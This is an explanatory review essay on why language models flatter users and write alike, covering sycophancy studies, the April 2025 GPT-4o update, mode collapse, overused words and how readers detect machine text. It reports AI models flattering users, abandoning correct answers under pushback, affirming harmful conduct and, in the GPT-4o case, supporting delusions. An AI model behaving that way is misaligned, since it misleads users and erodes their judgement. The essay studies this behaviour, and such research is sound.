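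Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. Models that had only learned to continue text already deferred to a claim in the question, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B. But they mostly kept their earlier answers when the user objected without giving a reason. Every version from later in training abandoned its answers more readily.

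These results rule out the explanation that a neutral model learns to flatter only from having its answers rated, but they are weaker evidence about large commercial models. The models Yang and colleagues tested have at most 8 billion parameters, and other language models wrote many of the example answers. Those other models had already gone through preference training, so the small ones may have learned to flatter from their answers. Sharma and colleagues followed a commercial model, Claude 2, through reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model adjusts to its rewards. It was sycophantic at the start, and some kinds of sycophancy then increased, including more favourable feedback on texts the user liked. Most likely, earlier training makes models sycophantic, and preference training can strengthen or weaken that tendency, depending on the reward.

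### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a reward going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon found that ChatGPT uncritically praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it also supported delusions and destructive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

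By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and gave little detail. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

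In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said it had combined several training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The formula shows how this could happen, although OpenAI published no numbers. Suppose the main reward scores criticism of a weak draft 0.2 higher than praise. With beta at 0.1 and a starting rate of 20%, the model would end up praising about 3% of weak drafts. If users' thumbs ratings then add 0.3 to praise, praise scores 0.1 higher overall and the model praises about 40%, even though the main reward still favours criticism. The thumbs ratings also come from the people receiving the praise, which is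 where Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback likely amplified the change.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the update generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided whether to release a model tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. That response was poor evidence that the model was safe to release, because the trial measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and user preferences, and a model that wins approval through flattery would do well on both.

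OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to hold back a model for behavioural problems even when its quantitative results are good.

### How often models side with users, and whether users like it

The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023 often went along with users who were wrong. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. All five assistants could match 15 famous poems to their authors, but when a user named the wrong poet, they often analysed the poem without correcting the mistake.

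Flattery in personal advice is harder to identify than factual errors like these, because requests for advice often have no correct answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared chatbots with people. In the October 2025 preprint of their study, they gave 11 models 3,027 general requests for advice and counted how often the answers explicitly affirmed what the user had done. People affirmed the user in 39% of cases. The models' rate was on average 47% higher, which is ambiguous and could mean 86% if the difference is in percentage points, as a chart caption suggests, or 57% if it is relative. The human answers came from advice columns and popular Reddit replies, which may be blunter than a friend's advice.

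The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster at fault, but the models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of cases. When given statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as deception or irresponsibility, the models affirmed the behaviour 47% of the time.

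Two experiments with 1,604 participants tested how people respond to flattery. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the community's verdict. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not to.

Participants rated the quality of the flattering answers 9% higher in both experiments. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, those who had used the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 62% and 28%.

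This seems to conflict with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people chose flattery only about half the time. But the flattering answers in that study were effusive, with openings such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and the judges were reading replies to someone else's question. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot took the participant's side in a quarrel. Many people who find a chatbot's compliments silly may still like to hear that they were right.

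A 9% difference in ratings is small, but the formula shows that even a small difference can be enough to make a model flatter users if a developer trains on it. Companies also have a commercial reason to tolerate flattery, since users say they would return to a chatbot that takes their side.

### Whether newer models flatter less

Recent models rarely fail the older factual tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran probes like those of Sharma and colleagues on four models, and almost every failure rate was at or near 0%, though the samples were small. However, when Claude Haiku 4.5 used ordinary step-by-step reasoning on ten posts whose authors a Reddit community had judged at fault, it accepted the author's account in half the cases. Tests that measure only whether a model sticks to a correct fact now miss most of the problem.

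Models differ widely on harder tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to elicit undue agreement with false, disputed or unverifiable claims. The models agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases, with several Claude models near the low end. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect. This matters for products that remember their users, although the experiment used invented profiles that matched the messages unusually well.

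Newer models are not clearly less sycophantic than older ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every model gave users more reasons for their position than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, and the small rise since 2024 could be due to chance. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score for Google's Gemini rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0.

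*FIGS* (2026) tested eight more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns and found that they were still often sycophantic and rarely cold. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, so developers and users have some control over it. But the same instruction made most of the models colder towards users who needed sympathy, which may be one reason why developers haven't simply turned sycophancy down.

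Models have become much better at defending a fact, but there is little sign that they have stopped taking their users' side. Which model someone uses now probably matters more than how recent it is.

### From the chat to the published page

Readers of LinkedIn posts and websites see only what people publish after these chats. Flattery in a chat could affect what people publish in two ways.

A chatbot may overpraise a weak draft, which its author then posts. Sharma and colleagues found direct evidence of overpraise when they asked assistants for feedback on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. Feedback on the same text became more positive when they added that the user had written or liked it, and more negative when they said the user disliked it. A writer who tells a chatbot "I wrote this" is therefore likely to get more praise than the draft deserves.

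A chatbot's praise may lead people to publish drafts they would otherwise have improved or dropped, though this is an inference. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make it plausible, since people became surer of themselves and less willing to change course after a chatbot affirmed them. But those participants were discussing quarrels, and someone who spends a minute on a post might publish it with or without praise.

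The model may also write puffery itself, as when it calls the manager's firm visionary. Bharadwaj and colleagues directly support part of this explanation by showing that reward models favour vague and jargon-laden answers more than people do. A model that learns from such rewards will tend to write in an inflated style. But the flattering answers in their study praised the user's question, not a third party such as a firm. The same training may also reward unsupported praise for the subject of a text, but this is an inference.

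Puffery may have causes other than preference training. Much of the writing about companies on the web is promotional, so a model could learn the style before that training begins. A user who asks for a post about their own firm may also want promotion, so the model may just be following instructions. We can't distinguish these explanations by measuring how positive machine-written websites are. A better test would give a model the same plain facts before and after preference training, ask for a company post each time, and count the claims of importance that the facts don't support. This would be fairly easy with the open models that Yang and colleagues used.

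## Why language models write alike

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In each one, a woman called Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam looks for clues. The prompt mentioned none of these details. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), the name Elara is typical of Google's Gemma models, while other models repeatedly use Elias.

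Any one of these stories could be good, and a reader who saw only one wouldn't notice anything odd. Sameness isn't always a fault, since correct answers to a factual question should agree. It becomes annoying when a request has many good answers but readers keep seeing the same one. Four things contribute to this repetition: short requests leave the model to fill in the details, judges like familiar wording, training narrows the range of answers, and millions of people use the same few models.

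### What a short request leaves out

A manager who asks a chatbot for a LinkedIn post about leadership knows details that the model doesn't, such as who resigned last spring and what the team said about it. The model has only the request, so it writes what leadership posts usually contain. Without any facts, keeping the post general is the safest way to avoid inventing details.

Models from different companies can also write similar product copy. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". The request didn't mention a material, a price or a designer, all of which a copywriter at the company would have known.

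Missing facts explain only part of the similarity, because models also remove personal material that writers supply. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. The models cut pronouns by 31–56% even when the researchers wanted only minimal edits. People who revised essays themselves typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

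### How a taste for familiar wording narrows the choice

People tend to like what they have met before, and they often take text that is easy to read as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that judges reward both the quality of an answer and how typical it is. They measure typicality by the probability the original model gives the answer:

> reward = quality + alpha × log(old probability)

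Alpha is the weight that judges put on typicality. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so a rare answer loses reward.

The formula for preference training in the previous section multiplies the old probability by exp(reward / beta), where beta sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The typicality part of the reward contributes exp(alpha × log(old probability) / beta), which equals the old probability raised to the power alpha/beta. Together they give

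> new probability = (old probability)^(1 + alpha/beta) × exp(quality / beta) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all the answers are equally good, the quality term cancels and only the power matters. Any power above 1 shifts probability towards the answer that was already the most likely.

The next table applies this to three equally good openings for the leadership post, with made-up starting probabilities and beta at 0.1.

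| Opening | alpha = 0 (power 1) | alpha = 0.1 (power 2) | alpha = 0.3 (power 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In today's fast-paced world, leadership matters more than ever. | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| Great leaders listen before they speak. | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| In March I promoted the wrong person. | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The middle column comes from squaring 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then dividing each by their sum, 0.46. An alpha of 0.1 is a mild preference. Judges who had it would choose the first opening over the third in only about 54% of pairs.

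An unusual opening is more likely to survive training if it is also better than the others. Suppose the third opening scores 0.2 higher on quality than the others, so that judges who ignored typicality would prefer it in 55% of pairs. With alpha at 0, training would raise its share from 10% to 45%. With alpha at 0.1, its share would rise only to 14%, and with alpha at 0.3 it would fall to about 0.5%. The narrowing should therefore be worst where many answers are about equally good, as with stories, jokes and LinkedIn posts.

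Zhang and colleagues tested whether real judges have this taste, using a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. Alpha was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, both clearly above zero.

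These numbers can't be used directly in the table, because the researchers measured typicality per token (a word or part of one), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Typical answers may also be clearer or better organised in ways that a correctness rating doesn't measure, in which case part of alpha reflects a preference for quality.

Replacing human judges with language models probably wouldn't help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models which seem to favour their own writing actually favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

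### How alike the answers are

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They then used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning and wording, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8.

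Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Answers to different requests have similarity scores of only 0.1 to 0.2, but a score of 0.8 between two answers to the same request partly reflects their shared topic, and usually a shared format and length. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, Jiang and colleagues had found about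 61% above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. So the answers do repeat ideas, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

Neither study compares the models with people, and this comparison is becoming hard to make. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from crowdworkers but dropped them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked language models for a metaphor about time, and most answers called it a river. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled answers from 43 of the models and found a river in 90.2% of those answers. People have used that metaphor since Heraclitus, so human writers might also choose it often. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

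### When the narrowing happens

Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of the open model Tülu 3 write poems, and scored the poems' diversity as 100% minus their average similarity. The original model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after preference training.

About 70% of the loss in diversity happened before any judge compared two answers, so judges' preference for typical wording can't directly explain that part. The example answers used in training may share a tone and layout that the model copies. The loss may also look larger than it is, because a model that can only continue text often strays from the request, and those off-topic answers count as diversity.

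Other studies disagree about the effect of training on examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which training on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. The evidence that preference training narrows a model's answers is more consistent.

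### Sentences built to the same pattern

Two texts can share few words and still sound alike. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) call such a sequence a template if it recurs often in a set of texts. They searched summaries of film reviews for six-word templates. On average, 95% of the models' summaries contained at least one, compared with 38% of the human texts.

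Length explains part of this gap, since a longer text has more chances to contain a template. Per word, GPT-4o used templates about as often as people who summarised the same films (0.041 against 0.040), while Llama 3 used them nearly four times as often. In news summaries, GPT-4o used them twice as often as people did. In summaries of medical evidence, 88% of the models' texts and 83% of people's contained a template. The difference is small because the genre is formulaic no matter who writes it.

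In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave six models about 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the result with what the human author wrote next, counting 66 features of grammar and style. They used 8,290 texts, from podcasts and film scripts to academic papers.

GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used twice as many nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts, whatever the genre, though it suits a novel better than a news report.

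Llama 3 was the most informative model because Meta released versions from before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Only the original version used most features at roughly human rates. The larger Llama models had much the same writing patterns as the smaller ones, so size wasn't the cause.

Shaib and colleagues traced templates to a model's first round of training. The earliest saved version of OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, had already learned its templates. A sample of that data contained 75% of the templates, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences.

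The two findings are compatible. A model can only overuse a pattern it has learned, and it learns many in the first round of training. Later training can then make a few of them far too common. It can also make a pattern less common. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), an original Llama model used a few em dashes and its assistant version used none, though the whole test involved only four dashes.

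### Where "delve" comes from

Before chatbots, scientists rarely wrote "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that suddenly became more common in scientific abstracts, probably because of language models. They found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data caused the overuse, which left preference training as a possible cause.

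In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave two versions of a small Llama model, the original and one trained to be an assistant, the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to continue. The original used "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, and the assistant used it 124.9 times. The assistant used 814 words significantly more than the original did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did. The original model's training data alone can't explain these habits, because the original learned from that data without acquiring them.

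Juzek and Ward then tested whether judges like such words. They recruited 400 people, most of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire judges in poorer countries. Participants chose between two abstracts with nearly the same content and length, and 52.4% of the time they picked the one with many more of the favoured words.

The result is weaker evidence of a preference than it appears. Each participant judged up to 20 pairs, and the researchers' regression, which accounts for this, puts the uncertainty at about three percentage points either way. That range includes 50%, which would mean no preference. The researchers had also removed every abstract containing "delve" or another of the best-known words, so the experiment did not directly test preferences for "delve". In pairs where the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", one of the words whose use had risen most, participants chose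 that version only 46.6% of the time.

Even if the preference is real, it is too small to explain the overuse by itself. With beta at 0.1, the formula for preference training turns a 52.4% preference into odds about 2.6 times as high, whereas "underscore" became 29 times as common. Reward models may exaggerate the judges' preferences, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found they do for jargon. The example answers may also already contain these words, especially if another language model wrote them. Counting these words after each stage of an open model's training, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy, would show which stage adds them.

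It is also unclear why judges might like these words. Some commentators suggested that "delve" is more common in the English of the African workers who judge answers, but Juzek and Ward note that later research hasn't confirmed this. Judges also tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the models may have sped up an ordinary change between generations. Alternatively, judges may skim unfamiliar text and treat impressive words as a sign of quality.

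The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it had no comparison group from richer countries. Researchers could show the same pairs to people of different ages in Lagos and London and give half of them plenty of time. If dialect explains the preference, the two cities should differ even among careful readers, but if skimming explains it, the preference should fade when people take longer.

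### Many writers, few models

A language model can repeat the same opening in many people's posts, whereas a human writer's favourite opening recurs only in that writer's own. If 1,000 managers asked the model in the right-hand column of the table for a post about leadership, about 940 of them would get an opening about today's fast-paced world. Each might find it acceptable because they wouldn't see the other 939. Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect, since different models often produce the same ideas. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models share training data or were trained on other models' output, but they didn't test either explanation.

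The effect may already be visible in what people publish. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), a preprint by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, found that the complexity of people's writing varied less from text to text after ChatGPT appeared, and that this variation dropped sharply at its launch. Other things may have changed at the same time, so the researchers also had models polish or rephrase human texts, which made the styles more alike but preserved the meaning. The group reached the same conclusion in a later analysis of more than 880,000 texts, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

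Individual writers have little reason to avoid writing alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI could improve the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar.

### Whether newer models differ

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on 12 topics. Answers from the same model on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues found in older models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors about time, compared with 90.2% in the older set. This drop is a small improvement at best, because the two studies also differed in their requests and in the developers they covered.

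The models' grammar hasn't changed much either. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested several open models and found that all of them still overused present participial clauses and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, except the Qwen models when they wrote fiction.

Language models have their own styles, but a model with a recognisable style can still make the same writing choices as other models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six models fell into separate groups, and that some models varied their style more than others.

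### What makes the output more varied

Making a model choose less probable words more often does little to reduce repeated sentence patterns. When Shaib and colleagues changed the settings that control word choice in OLMo, between 96% and 98% of its film summaries still contained one of these patterns, which they call templates.

Changing the request works better. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers and the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. A model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but if asked for a range of jokes, it should give a typical range. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, as measured by software. People who rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also noticed a difference.

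| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list achieved nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that on questions with many valid answers, asking for probabilities worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for a list of all the answers.

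Both kinds of list lowered writing quality somewhat, though less in larger models. More elaborate versions, such as telling the model to think step by step first, improved it in larger models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality, and if AI judges favour predictable text, they may underrate unusual writing.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried simpler changes to the prompt, such as telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers too unclear to classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The researchers didn't measure whether the metaphors got better or worse.

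Developers can also change how they train models. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that keep good but rare answers in the training data or directly reward novelty. These methods would help people who never think to ask for five versions.

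## The signs readers use, and how often they are right

Readers who think a text is machine-written usually point to something specific, such as a word, a dash or a sentence pattern. The most complete list of these signs is *Signs of AI writing*, by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who look for undisclosed chatbot text in the encyclopedia. Its examples come from real articles, drafts and comments.

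The editors warn that people write this way too, since models learned from human writing. They also warn that the signs are only symptoms of serious problems that are harder to see, such as an invented source or a claim that its source doesn't support. Removing the bold type from an article but leaving the invented source makes the problem harder to find.

Most of the examples below describe an imaginary business, Harlow's Bakery, which opened in 1987 and employs six people.

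### Inflated claims and vague sources

One sign readers use is puffery, a claim of significance that no fact supports, such as "The opening of Harlow's Bakery marked a pivotal moment in the town's culinary history." Models write such claims about almost anything. Wikipedia's article on Bacnotan, a town in the Philippines, once included the claim that the origin of the town's name highlighted "the transformative power of unity".

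AI-generated writing often has a promotional tone, as in "Nestled in the heart of the high street, the bakery boasts a vibrant selection of loaves." Wikipedia's editors find this tone even when users ask for an encyclopedic style. Some rewrites add promotional language despite being described in their edit summaries as removing it. Newer models are subtler and tend to avoid obvious superlatives such as "the best".

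WikiProject AI Cleanup attributes both signs to training data, in which general praise is more common than unusual facts. A model therefore tends to replace an unusual fact with praise. For example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry".

"Observers have praised the bakery's commitment to quality" is an example of vague attribution. The sentence has the form of a sourced opinion but names nobody. A model that has learned from many sourced opinions can reproduce the form without a source. Chatbots that search the web can name real publications, but the editors find that these chatbots sometimes attribute opinions to publications that never printed them.

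Other texts mention press coverage without saying what it reported, as in "Regional media outlets have featured the bakery." In August 2025 someone added a sentence to the Wikipedia article on an Adelaide pancake restaurant, saying that ABC News had mentioned the restaurant in coverage of incidents nearby, "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue". The reference for this sentence didn't exist. Wikipedia's guidelines ask for independent coverage of a subject, and its editors think models may therefore be writing an argument that the subject deserves an article instead of the article itself.

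A newer sign is describing a connection vaguely, as in "Jane Harlow was associated with leadership of the bakery" instead of "Jane Harlow ran the bakery". In October 2026 the editors listed this among the five most common signs in new machine-written text on Wikipedia. They don't explain why it is common, but part of the reason may be that a vague claim is harder to get wrong.

### Sentence patterns and favoured words

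Many readers now recognise negative parallelism, in which the writer rejects one description to make another sound better, as in "It's not just a bakery, it's a community." In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied a related phrase, "rather than", in computational linguistics papers. It appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. They also cite a study of web articles in which GPT-6 Astra used phrases of this general kind about 12 times as often as people did.

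"Rather than" is often useful, so two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which paper each came from. Almost none of the 2019 uses annoyed them, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses did. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, but each could expect to find at least one in about half of the 2026 papers. In the annoying uses, the rejected alternative was more likely to be something nobody would propose, as in "The bakery uses flour rather than sawdust".

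Zamaraeva and colleagues found that judges and reward models favour answers with this construction, and that telling a model to be honest makes the model use it more often. They suspect preference training is the cause. A judge comparing two short answers may find one such contrast precise, but doesn't see it repeated thirty times in the same paper.

Another familiar pattern is the list of three, as in "The bakery offers warmth, tradition and connection." Models are more likely than people to list things in threes, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The analysis suggests that models overuse patterns that were overrepresented in their training data.

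Models also use certain words unusually often, as in "Its sourdough is a testament to meticulous craft." Pew's list of 27 words and phrases includes "delve", "tapestry" and "vibrant", but also ordinary words such as "key" and "significant". As the previous section explained, models use such words heavily partly because training can amplify a slight preference among judges.

### Dashes, bold type and headings

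The sentence "Good bread — made slowly — brings people together" contains two em dashes. Most keyboards have no key for them, so people have to use a shortcut, a menu or an autocorrect rule. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out that typing one is therefore often a deliberate choice for a person, while a model produces one as easily as a comma.

Models vary widely in how often they use em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* tested twelve models under instructions to avoid Markdown, a simple code in which asterisks produce bold type and hash signs produce headings. Meta's Llama models used no em dashes, while GPT-4.1 used 9.1 per 1,000 words. Headings and bold type almost disappeared from the answers, but the dashes remained in most models. According to the paper, models learn to structure text from Markdown, and the dash survives a ban on formatting because it also belongs in ordinary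 prose.

Bold labels and headings look natural in a chat window but odd in a 150-word post, as in "**Why it matters:** Fresh bread builds community." If a user pastes a chatbot's answer into a site that doesn't render Markdown, readers may see the asterisks and hash signs. The digital agency Opace argues in *The folk signals, measured* (2026) that formatting is better evidence of how a text reached the page than of who wrote it. Programmers often use the same symbols in their own notes, and a publishing system can strip them from a chatbot's article.

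### Leftover chatbot phrases and invented references

Phrases like "Certainly! Here is a more engaging version of your post" get into published text when users copy a chatbot's whole answer, including the words addressed to them. A comment on a Wikipedia noticeboard in July 2026 contained three alternative versions of one sentence, the first marked "Recommended".

A model can also invent a reference, such as a 2019 article on Harlow's in a nonexistent *Journal of Regional Baking*. It has learned what references look like, so it can produce a plausible one without looking anything up. An invented reference is one of the most useful signs because readers can check for it with a search.

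Leftover phrases and invented references are much stronger evidence than style, but they only show that a chatbot produced part of the text, and a person may have written the rest.

### Signs of machine-written comments

Suppose the owner of Harlow's bakery writes on LinkedIn that she stopped using quick-rise yeast and lost some customers who wanted cheaper bread. A machine-written comment might read: "What a powerful reminder that quality takes time! Your decision to give up quick-rise yeast shows real commitment to your craft."

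One sign is a comment that praises a post and then restates it. A model usually has only the post to work with. Under a bakery's post, a customer might ask whether the old rolls are coming back, but a model has never bought bread there, and the person running the account usually hasn't told it anything else. People who comment only to be noticed also praise and restate, so this pattern is better evidence that a comment is empty than that a machine wrote it.

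### How much one sign proves

How much a sign proves depends on how common it is in machine-written and human-written texts. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

> likelihood ratio = share of machine-written texts with the sign / share of human-written texts with the sign

A ratio of 1 means that the sign is useless. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the ratio with what the reader believed beforehand:

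> odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

We can estimate these ratios from Opace's measurements. The agency is not a neutral source, since it offers AI content tools, but it tested the popular signs on 5,935 pairs of machine-written and human-written texts, matched by type and length. For each sign, it set a threshold that only 1% of the human texts exceeded, then measured the percentage of machine-written texts that exceeded it. If 7.2% did, the likelihood ratio is 7.2.

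Suppose one text in ten on a site is machine-written. Before a reader looks for any signs, the odds that a given text is machine-written are 1 to 9. The last column shows the probability that a text is machine-written if it exceeds the threshold for one sign.

| Sign, in unusually large amounts | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of three | 1.1 | 11% |
| Stock phrases such as "dive into" | 1.9 | 17% |
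| Favoured words | 6.6 | 42% |
| Em dashes | 7.2 | 44% |

A text with far more dashes than usual is still more likely to be human-written than machine-written. A single dash is much weaker evidence of machine writing, because many human texts have one. Missing signs are almost no evidence that a person wrote the text. About 93% of the machine-written texts stayed below the dash threshold, so a text below it is still 9% likely to be machine-written.

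Several signs together can be strong evidence. If a text exceeds the thresholds for both dashes and favoured words, the reader can multiply the ratios to get 47.5, which raises the probability to 84%. With all four signs, the probability is 92%.

This multiplication assumes that the signs occur independently, which is probably too optimistic. A marketing writer who often uses dashes may also often use "vibrant". If 5% of dash-heavy human texts also had many favoured words, instead of 1%, the second ratio would fall from 6.6 to 1.3. The two signs together would then give a probability of only 51%.

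Leftover chatbot phrases, by contrast, are strong evidence because people almost never write them. If, to use made-up rates, they appear in one machine-written text in 50 and one human text in 10,000, the ratio is 200, and a single phrase raises the probability that a text is machine-written from 10% to 96%. The real ratio must also be large.

The probability that a text with the same heavy use of dashes is machine-written also depends on how common machine-written texts are. It is 88% if half of all texts are machine-written, but only 7% if 1% are.

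### How well readers do

People with no special experience do little better than chance at recognising AI-generated text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether AI or a person had written profiles for job applications, dating sites and holiday lets. In the three main experiments, they were right 50–52% of the time. Paying people for correct answers didn't help, and neither did telling them after each profile whether they had been right.

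The participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by chance, so they shared rules of thumb, many of which were wrong.

| Feature of the profile | Effect on suspicion | Who actually wrote such profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% more likely to suspect a machine | 23% more likely to be machine-written |
| Repetition | 8% more likely | 47% more likely to be machine-written |
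| Grammatical problems | 5% more likely | 15% less likely to be machine-written |
| Long words or rare word pairs | More likely | Mostly people |
| First person or family topics | Less likely | No significant difference |

People could have reached 58.8% accuracy by relying only on nonsense and repetition. The wrong rules are also easy to exploit. Participants judged 65.7% of machine-written profiles to be human when the profiles were selected for the features people trusted, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people.

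Those profiles came from models older than ChatGPT, but most later studies reach similar conclusions. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews several. Experienced running coaches often couldn't recognise machine-written half-marathon training plans, and spine surgeons couldn't pick out machine-written personal statements. In one study, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. Their suspicion therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, lower than a stock phrase's.

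*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an online experiment with 1,054 participants, also found that people couldn't reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news, even when the machine-written text came from small open models. Participants who reported more expertise in the subject did better. Accuracy fell after about 30 articles, but the average participant judged only two, so this result must come from a small minority of participants.

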